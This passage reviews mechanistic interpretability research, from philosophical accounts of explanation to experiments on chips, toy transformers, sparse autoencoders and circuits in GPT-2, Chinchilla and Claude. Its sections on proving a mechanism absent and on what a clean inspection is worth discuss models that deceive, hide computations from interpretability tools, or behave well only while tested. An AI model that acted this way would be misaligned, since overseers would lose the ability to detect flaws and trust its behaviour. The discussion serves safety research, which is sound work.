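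As a remedy, Kästner and Crook recommend working as biologists do, combining many methods and revising hypotheses as evidence comes in. They describe how Olah and colleagues studied curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the curve detectors' connections back towards the input. To test whether the neurons were responding only to particular curved objects rather than to curves in general, they tried artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons responded to those too. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following the explanation, and its responses closely resembled the original's. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be described in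 a few sentences.

This is a strong result, and it shows that an explanation doesn't have to be about as long as the thing it explains. But it covers only curves in the early layers of one image classifier, so it doesn't provide the understanding of a whole system that was supposed to be the approach's advantage. Kästner and Crook accept that explaining large models will be difficult and take a lot of resources, but they don't consider it hopeless, because patterns recur within a network, software can do some of the searching, and findings about one model may apply to others. They add that researchers need not explain every parameter, and that how much explanation is enough depends on what people want it for.

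### A four-word definition

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the study of model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

- *Model-level* means that the explanation is about the network itself and why it gives each possible next token the probability it does. It is not about the product built around the network, which may search the web or pass work between several models.
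- *Ontic* means that the explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. A convenient fiction that helps people predict the output does not qualify.
- *Causal-mechanistic* means that the explanation traces, step by step and without gaps, how the parts produce the output. A correlation, a statement of what a part is for, or a general law would not be enough.
- *Falsifiable* means that an experiment could show the explanation to be wrong.

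Swapping France for China in the Louvre example is an experiment of this kind. Kästner and Crook ask for a severe test, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for a test that a false hypothesis would very probably fail. They think the hand-built curve circuit passed one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. To be explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs D, it must also match the model along the way:

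sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for inputs in D,

where sᵢ is the activation that the explanation predicts at layer i and xᵢ is the model's actual activation. An explanation that goes straight from the Louvre to Paris and one that goes through France give the same answer, but at most one of them can match the middle layers of a given model.

The definition allows some kinds of incompleteness. D can be as narrow as sentences about landmarks, so an explanation may ignore everything else the model does. How close the match has to be depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that a guarantee may need a closer match than monitoring or steering. But they do not allow unexplained steps between cause and effect. This condition is hard to meet for methods that leave part of every activation unexplained.

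They also acknowledge that an explanation of a model may be little help in understanding a system that contains it. Studying one bird does not explain how a flock moves, and interacting AI agents might likewise do things that no analysis of a single agent would predict.

### Whether there is one correct set of parts

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams et al.) argues that a network has no one true list of parts, though the word "ontic" might suggest it does. The paper points out that biologists find mechanisms inside mechanisms. An account of a reflex treats a neuron's firing as a simple event, but the firing has its own explanation in terms of ion channels opening and closing. Neither level is more real or more mechanistic, and which one matters depends on what the researcher wants to predict or change. The paper therefore dismisses Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint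 that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, since a pattern spread over a whole layer can also be part of a mechanism.

Williams and colleagues also object to contrasting mechanisms with behaviour. A system's failures are often evidence of how it works. If a model named the right capital for famous museums and the wrong one for obscure museums in the same country, that would be evidence, even before anyone examined its activations, against a shared step in which the model identifies the country and then names its capital.

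Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less pluralist, holding that a network contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, although the best version for a particular person depends on what that person knows and wants. This disagreement affects how to judge sparse autoencoders that find different features in the same model. If there are many legitimate ways to divide a model into parts, we should expect some of these differences. But then the share of the model that researchers have explained also depends on how they divided it. Researchers have also proved that several incompatible explanations can fit the same small network.

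### Explanatory optimism

Even a perfect method would be of limited use if it found concepts that people could not grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to the model's computation but that nobody could ever translate into human terms. The term excludes concepts that people currently lack but could learn with effort and good teaching.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that concepts humans cannot understand are rare or unimportant the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence like a neural network, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They offer the principle as a conjecture and do not argue for it, but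 they believe that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if even the weak form is false.

Kästner and Crook see little reason to think that networks contain anything so alien, because scientists have often invented the concepts they needed. The curve detectors are only modest evidence for this view, since people already had the concept of a curve. A concept that researchers first lacked and then learned to use would be better evidence.

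The weak form may be too weak for safety, because a researcher could understand most of what matters in a model and still be unable to understand the one mechanism that makes it dangerous. This is more likely if researchers measure "most" by how much of the variation in activations an explanation accounts for, an option Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest, because common behaviour contributes far more to that variation than rare behaviour does.

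### Knowing the rule but not the result

Someone can understand every part of a system and still be unable to predict what it will do. For example, the cellular automaton rule 110 is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Despite this simple rule, the automaton can carry out any computation that a computer can, and no general method predicts its long-run behaviour. According to *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram called such systems computationally irreducible and suggested that this irreducibility explains why complex systems are so hard to model.

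The 2022 online essay *The limited upside of interpretability* applies this idea to advanced AI. It argues that an AI agent acting in a complicated environment is plausibly irreducible, so the most efficient way to find out what it will do is to run it in that environment, and studying its internals offers no shortcut. As a warning, the essay cites the Human Brain Project, which tried to simulate the brain from the bottom up and, in the essay's view, failed because of irreducibility. Commenters blamed bad management and excessive ambition instead. A single failed project is poor evidence for either explanation.

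According to the essay, a coarse model that ignores most of the detail can still make reliable predictions of limited scope. Fisher's principle in evolutionary biology, for example, predicts that most sexually reproducing species have about as many male offspring as female, but it does not predict any other trait.

Physicists have tested whether irreducibility rules out coarse predictions, and it does not. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replaced groups of cells in automata with single cells and looked for a new rule that would govern the simplified pattern. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains the condition that the new rule has to meet. Simplifying the starting pattern and then applying the new rule must give the same result as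 running the original automaton and simplifying at the end. In symbols,

G(C(x)) = C(Fᵀ(x)),

where x is the starting pattern, C is the simplification, Fᵀ is T steps of the original rule, and G is one step of the new rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such rules for several automata, and the one for rule 110 was much simpler and predictable.

Even when a simplified version of a system is predictable, it cannot answer every broad question about that system. The cellular automaton rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no general method can answer some yes-or-no questions about its future. A predictable simplification of rule 110 cannot provide such a method, because it is predictable as a result of discarding the information those questions depend on. A simplified description of an AI system might be enough to predict whether it will deceive its users, just as the temperature of a gas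 can be described without tracking each molecule, or the answer might depend on details the description leaves out.

One commenter on the 2022 essay gave the example of AlphaZero, which plays chess and other board games far better than any person. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. If researchers found that an unfamiliar chess network searched ahead and gave high values to winning positions, they could guess that it would play well before seeing it play a game. The essay's author answered that such predictions rest on assumptions that may not hold in a new environment. Another commenter replied that the same is true of every science except fundamental physics, and that coarse models work much better in chemistry than in ecology. The commenters have the stronger argument. Irreducibility rules out detailed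 forecasts of what an advanced agent will do, but only experiments can show which coarse predictions hold.

The argument hardly matters for a language model's answer to a single known prompt, because running the model is easy. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten tokens, which is too many to test, so no one can learn by running the model that it never gives a dangerous answer.

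### Proving that a mechanism is absent

Amodei hopes that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to do what its developers have forbidden. A claim that all jailbreaks are blocked, or that a model has no tendency to deceive, is a claim that something is absent from the model. One counterexample can refute it, but researchers cannot establish it by finding harmless mechanisms unless they know they have looked everywhere.

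One of Nanda's main arguments in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) is that researchers might use interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but that finding no sign of misalignment would be only weak evidence that it is aligned. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He asked whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model, 99%, or 99.99%. Their tools make errors and miss features, and models seem to contain a long tail of special cases and partly learned heuristics alongside some clean structure. He also thought that a capable model might learn to hide its computations from the tools.

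Nanda recommended combining interpretability with behavioural tests, and did not conclude that the tests are better. A model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, and he thought it unfair to demand certainty from one approach but not the other. He expected neither to be highly reliable against AI much more intelligent than people, though he was less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

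To get around this problem, a reader proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where a deceptive mechanism might be hiding. One reply accepted this in principle but pointed out that existing explanations fall far short of 99.9%. Another questioned what "understood" would mean. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations can carry information that isn't captured by its labels, for instance in the exact strength of each feature, so a deceptive mechanism might survive in the part researchers believed they understood. Many pieces that make sense individually might also do something unexpected in combination.

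Even an unexplained remainder of 0.1% would be a billion parameters in a model with a trillion, enough for 20,000 circuits the size of InceptionV1's curve detector. Nobody can tell from the percentage whether any of those circuits is harmful.

Another commenter argued that developers do not need to prove that deception is absent. If each generation of models helps to train the next, and successive generations tend either to hide their aims more or to cooperate more, developers would only need to know whether deception is rising or falling. But measured deception would also fall if models were getting better at hiding it from the tools.

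### What a clean inspection is worth

An inspection of a model's internals can be useful without proving that the model is flawed or sound. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 10% of models have a certain hidden flaw, and that an inspection detects the flaw in 80% of the models that have it but wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw, and the inspection detects 80 of them and misses 20. Of the 900 models without the flaw, it wrongly flags 45 and passes 855.

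A developer whose model passes is therefore in the position of someone who has drawn one of 875 models, 20 of which are flawed:

P(flaw | clean result) = 20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

P(flaw | alarm) = 80 / (80 + 45) = 64%

The clean result lowers the probability of a flaw to 2.3%, less than a quarter of what it was, and the alarm raises it above 50%. Either result could reasonably change a decision about whether to release the model. But neither proves whether the flaw is present, and a 2.3% chance may be far too high if the flaw could cause a disaster. For a clean result to bring the probability below 0.1%, the inspection would have to catch about 99.1% of flaws.

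A second check helps if it misjudges different models from the first. If a behavioural test had the same error rates as the inspection and its mistakes were independent, a model that passed both would have about a 0.5% chance of being flawed. The second pass would add almost nothing if both methods missed the same flaws. Nanda therefore values interpretability as one safeguard among several, even if it is no more accurate than the others. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda thinks that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, provided other techniques catch what it misses. That is about 81% of concepts at any given moment, though detecting a concept is easier than recognising a flaw.

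The calculation depends heavily on where the flaw is. Suppose researchers arrived at the 80% because they had explained 80% of the model, would recognise the flaw anywhere in that part, and assumed it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model. If only 20% of such flaws are in the explained part, the inspection catches 20 out of 100 flawed models. A clean result then lowers the probability of a flaw only from 10% to about 8.6%, and an alarm raises it only to about 31%. If the same 80% of the model is explained but 98% of such flaws are in that part, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.2%.

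The share of a model's flaws that researchers find may be higher or lower than the share of the model they can explain. It could be higher because Nanda guesses, though he says he can't be sure, that important capabilities such as deception belong to the clean part of a model. Researchers can also choose to study the parts most relevant to danger, such as those involved in planning. But an explanation based on ordinary text is likely to miss a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, and training that penalises whatever the tools detect will tend to favour flaws they can't detect. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and a developer who read "80% explained" as "80% of flaws caught" would have that false confidence. To learn the detection rate, researchers have to inspect models whose flaws they already know, and then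 judge whether unknown flaws would be as easy to find.

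## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Nobody has a correct explanation of a large language model to check new ones against. To find out how far they can trust their methods, researchers also test them on simpler systems, where they know the right answer in advance or can check a proposed answer on every possible input. In another test, they erase everything a network has learned and see whether a method still appears to find something.

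### A video game chip as a laboratory animal

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) avoided it by applying neuroscience's standard methods to a computer chip, the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed a nearly identical chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulation accurate enough to run classic video games. Jonas and Kording recorded activity in the simulated chip and damaged it as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

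Jonas and Kording took their inspiration from Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay "Can a biologist fix a radio?", a critique of molecular biology. Lazebnik imagined biologists obtaining many identical radios, shooting metal particles at them, and noting which damaged component went with which fault. By his standard, someone understands a radio when they can repair a broken one. Jonas and Kording wanted a more complicated machine that engineers still understood completely. Computer science students learn how a microprocessor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using modules such as registers, which hold numbers, and a unit that adds them.

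Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time and checked which of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were each needed by all three games, and the remaining 385 by only one or two. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and tests with more games would probably show that other games need them too. A researcher who did not know how the chip worked might still conclude that they were Donkey Kong transistors.

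Recording the chip's activity was just as misleading. Jonas and Kording found some transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, as a visual neuron's firing rate might, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Whole regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for inferring which regions influence one another found some real connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some components closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Knowing about these signals does little to explain how the chip processes information.

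Two of these mistakes closely resemble ones that can occur in research on language models. If removing an attention head makes a model get questions about capitals wrong, the head may still do something much more general, such as carrying information to the end of a sentence. A feature's subject matter also may not reveal its role, as with the security features in Claude Mythos Preview.

However, interpretability researchers can do more than Jonas and Kording did. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers can come close to this by choosing prompts that differ in one respect, such as one about the Louvre and one about the Colosseum. They can also transplant activations from one run to another instead of only destroying parts. Jonas and Kording described their study as a check on the naive use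 of standard methods, and they expected that the right hypothesis about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test. For instance, someone who already understood binary numbers might succeed in looking for an adder. But the methods they tried produced plenty of data without leading them to such a hypothesis.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found a hypothesis that survived unusually thorough testing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, which is like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours. Nobody knew beforehand how the network would do this, but there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so they could check an explanation against all of them.

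The researchers trained the network on 30% of the sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds a and b as follows:

1. It converts each number to an angle by multiplying it by w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
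2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the total angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It compares the total with the angle of every possible answer c:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
   This equals 1, the largest possible value, when c is correct.
4. It does this for several values of k and adds the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

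The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example 55 + 71. The ordinary sum is 126, so the answer modulo 113 is 13. With k = 14, each unit is worth 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°. Ignoring complete turns, 55 becomes 293.1° and 71 becomes 286.7°, which add up to 219.8°, the same angle as for 13.

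One value of k is not enough, because 21 lies at almost the same angle as 13. The other four values separate them:

| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The table gives every k equal weight, whereas the network gives some more weight than others.

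Some of the evidence for this account comes from inspecting the network's internals. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies (values of k) were prominent in the numbers the network uses to represent its inputs, and later stages relied on five of those. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. The cosines in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers.

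Nanda and colleagues also tested the algorithm by intervening on the network. When they replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the values from the formula, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. This last result is strong evidence for the algorithm, but it also means that the network does not match the algorithm exactly, because it contains leftovers that make it slightly worse at addition.

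The explanation let Nanda and colleagues detect a change during training that testing the network's answers would have missed. They went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. The circuit had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on unseen sums stayed poor. Performance jumped afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. This shows an advantage of looking inside a network, although the researchers knew which frequencies to measure because they had already studied the finished network. They had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

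The analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network was small and used a single circuit for a single task. The results were broadly similar for networks with other numbers of layers and other prime numbers in place of 113. But similar networks can learn a different method. As *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) showed that transformers trained on modular addition arrange the numbers in circles and then use one of two algorithms. The "Clock" resembles the way people read a clock, and the "Pizza" is unfamiliar but understandable. A researcher who found only the circles would not know which algorithm the network was using. Even on a task this simple, an explanation of one network needs to be tested before it is applied to another.

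### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A method can also fail by finding meaning where there is none. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders for this failure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced each model's parameters with random numbers. In one version they kept the original word representations, and in another they randomised those too. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the intact and the randomised models.

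Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a common automated procedure. A language model is given passages that activate a feature and writes a description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict whether marked words in other passages activate the feature. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high score for interpretability.

In many settings, features from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained models. Scores came close to chance only in a control that gave a trained model new random noise in place of each word, even when a word repeated. Among smaller models, features from trained models scored noticeably better than those from randomised ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This is discouraging because people most want to understand large models.

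The features in the randomised models were real but shallow. One was active on the letters "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and its automated description was that it represented people or entities with authority over something. A random network converts the same word to the same pattern each time, and since any given word is rare in ordinary text, an autoencoder can learn to pick it out. Features like this are easy to score well on, because someone who knows the word can predict when the feature will be active.

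Heap and colleagues were able to separate the two kinds of model by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the activity became more widely spread in later layers, as one would expect if features there stood for more abstract ideas, while in randomised models most features remained tied to one or a few words. The researchers claim only that average interpretability scores are poor evidence that autoencoders learn more from trained models than from random ones, not that autoencoders learn nothing more. They originally called the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title is clearer that the problem lies in the scores.

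Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that interpretability scores could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure about chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the first result fits their own finding about small models. They think chess differs because useful chess concepts, unlike words, need not be rare.

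Interventions, such as the experiment that replaced France with China inside Claude, also need controls, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They left the language model intact but limited what the autoencoder could learn. An autoencoder has one set of weights that determines when each feature is active and another that holds the feature's direction. In different versions, they fixed one set or the other at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start.

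One of their tests, on a small Google model called Gemma, was to edit one fact without disturbing related ones. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The version with limited movement scored 0.73, against 0.72 for a normal autoencoder. Its interpretability score was slightly lower, at 0.87 against 0.90.

This comparison understates the importance of learning. The limit was a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows a turn of about 37°. A direction that starts out unrelated to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal autoencoders, so learning the directions did help. But on another test, which used a single feature to recognise concepts such as the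 sentiment of a review, completely fixed directions did as well as learned ones in at least one setting. Both were right 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. They regard their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders in general.

### Too many explanations

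Even when a network has certainly learned a task, several explanations of how it works may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough for a computer to list those explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR). It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only if exactly one of them is 1.

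XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways. One method checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks that the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Both give the right output for all four combinations of inputs, and a mechanistic explanation has to establish which method the network uses and where.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual approaches. They first searched for circuits by keeping some of the neurons and connections and deleting the rest, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations consistent with their activity, or 45,543 interpretations in all. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as an algorithm's steps should. They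 found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The same activations can support different interpretations of a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who treats anything above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes "or", while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes "and".

As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits, each a possible explanation of the network, rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had just one explanation, and preferring the simplest did not single one out.

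These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different explanations even if one only has an extra connection, which would not matter to someone who wants to know the algorithm. And with only four combinations of inputs, even with some noise added, there are few ways to rule out a wrong explanation. The account of modular addition had to fit 12,769 sums and the detailed activity of hundreds of neurons, so it is much less likely to fit by coincidence, though Nanda and colleagues, unlike Méloux and colleagues, did not list every rival explanation.

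Méloux and colleagues ask whether having more than one explanation matters. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network can use any explanation that does this well. They mention a dispute over a method that searches activations for the steps of a proposed algorithm. Critics argued that its interventions could activate pathways the network does not normally use, and so misrepresent how it works. Defenders replied, in part, that the explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. This is a good reply if the purpose is practical help, but weaker if it is a guarantee.

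For those who need a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to show why any parts it omits do not matter. This would rule out many of the rival explanations, but also nearly every existing explanation of a language model.

### From a known answer to an unknown one

A test with a known answer shows whether a method can find that answer under the conditions of the test. Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues illustrates how much those conditions can matter. They chose 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space and created artificial activations by adding together about 20 features at a time. They then configured four kinds of sparse autoencoder with the total number of features and the number usually active.

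When all features were equally common, one kind, called TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, even though their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real models. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variation. All four found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

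A researcher who had run only the first version could have concluded that TopK finds every feature. Heap and colleagues had also recovered artificial features almost perfectly, but in an easier test with 512 features in 256 dimensions. The failure on rare features is the most relevant result for safety, since a dangerous mechanism may seldom be active. Autoencoders may miss a different share of features in language models, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues think this independence made their test easier than the real task.

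It is also uncertain whether the problem of rival explanations persists in large models. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a somewhat larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. One of their own results suggests a possible reason. When they trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations per operation fell, at least up to four operations. A language model performs an enormous number of tasks, so it may have less spare capacity for rival explanations.

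Experiments on small networks can't settle whether mechanistic interpretability is useful for language models. Researchers can plant a known flaw in a full-sized model, but they can then check a method's findings only against that flaw.

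## How much of a language model has been explained

Estimates of how much of a language model researchers have explained range from less than 2% to about 90%, mainly because they measure different things. One study measures how well a few parts of a model reproduce a single behaviour, while another counts the neurons that someone could label. Researchers can't combine these figures into one overall percentage, but each shows what they have explained and how far a reader can trust the explanation.

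### Two names in a small model

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". They found that the model reaches it in roughly three steps:

1. Some attention heads detect, at the second "John", that this name has occurred before.
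2. Other heads carry that information to the final "to" and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Those later heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the answer.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some have roles that a simple account of the task would leave out. A few make the right answer less likely, and some backup heads contribute mainly when researchers disable the heads that normally copy the name.

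Wang and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for by comparing the scores the model gives the two names before it converts scores into probabilities. In the full model, the right name scored 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences, the difference fell to about 3.1, or 87% of its original size, and the odds fell to about 22 to 1.

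The 87% applies only to the choice between two names, not to why the model expects a name at all rather than "the" or "his". The averaged activations may help the model expect a name, because they come from sentences of the same kind. The circuit also leaves all the model's perceptrons running, and their contribution is unexplained.

An average over many sentences can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the full model's differences on two sentences were 4 and 3, and the circuit's were 6 and 0.5. The circuit would be far off on both, yet its average of 3.25 would be 93% of the model's 3.5. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found a more general problem in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*: faithfulness scores changed a lot with seemingly minor decisions about how to remove the rest of the model, so a score partly reflects the researchers' choices. Wang and colleagues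 had also reported evidence that their circuit was incomplete. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the full model should affect both about equally, but a search found sets of heads for which it did not.

Despite these doubts, the explanation has been useful beyond the sentences it came from. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar circuit in a larger GPT-2 model. This circuit shares about 78% of its heads with the circuit for a different task, naming the colour of one of several objects. The model was poor at the colour task, but they raised its accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7% by adjusting four heads so that the colour circuit worked more like the one for names. An explanation of one narrow behaviour can evidently help with another, at least when the two tasks have a similar structure.

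### The letter of the right answer

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* whether the same kind of work was possible on a much larger model. They chose DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small, and gave it multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. They studied only the last step, in which the model produces the letter for the text it has identified as correct, and did not try to explain how it identifies that text.

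The standard tools worked on a model of this size. Using patching and inspection of attention patterns, Lieberum and colleagues identified a small set of heads and perceptrons that determine the output, including "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer. They could compress the information these heads use to a small fraction of its original size without making the model worse at ordinary questions. Some of the remaining information seemed to represent an item's position in a list, such as third.

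If the heads used only position, replacing the letters A to D with random letters should make no difference. When Lieberum and colleagues did this, their account explained only part of what the heads did, so the heads must also have been using something else. The explanation would have looked complete on questions in the usual format, and the gap appeared only when the labels changed. For anyone hoping to use such an explanation to predict a model's behaviour in new situations, this result is more discouraging than a low score on familiar questions would have been.

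### Tracing one answer at a time

Both of these studies started with a behaviour and asked which parts produce it. Anthropic's attribution graphs start with a single prompt and trace the computation that led to a particular next token. The method involves building a stand-in for the model that is easier to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to do this in *Circuit Tracing*:

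1. They train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's perceptrons. Each of its features reads the model's activations at one layer and can add to the perceptron outputs of that layer and every later one. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations, whereas a transcoder reproduces the step that turns one set of activations into the next.
2. They replace the perceptrons with the transcoder. The result is the replacement model.
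3. For the prompt they want to explain, they keep the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original model. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder is wrong, so that the final output matches exactly.
4. They calculate how much each feature contributed to the features after it, and prune the weak connections.

The last step is possible because, with attention fixed, contributions simply add up. Leaving out constants, the input to a feature t is

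input(t) = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + a₃w₃ₜ + … + errors,

where a₁ is the activation of the first earlier feature, w₁ₜ is the strength of its connection to t, and so on. The contributions from the words of the prompt enter in the same way.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". It also showed a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed that the graph had identified a real intermediate step. The direct route shows that a model can look up a fact and work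 it out at the same time.

Other graphs showed behavior that few people would have predicted from how models are trained. Ameisen told O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that models often select what to write several tokens in advance, even though they produce only one token at a time. In one case, features for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet. Suppressing them made the model end the line with a different rhyme.

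Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The prompts were not a random sample of what people ask Claude, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of its behaviour has been explained. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their error terms guarantee the right output even where the features are wrong. Without these terms, the best replacement for a smaller research model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

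Attribution graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to one word rather than another. When GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John, how it selects which name to attend to is most of the explanation. An attribution graph might show "Mary" being moved to the end of the sentence but not the selection mechanism that Wang and colleagues discovered.

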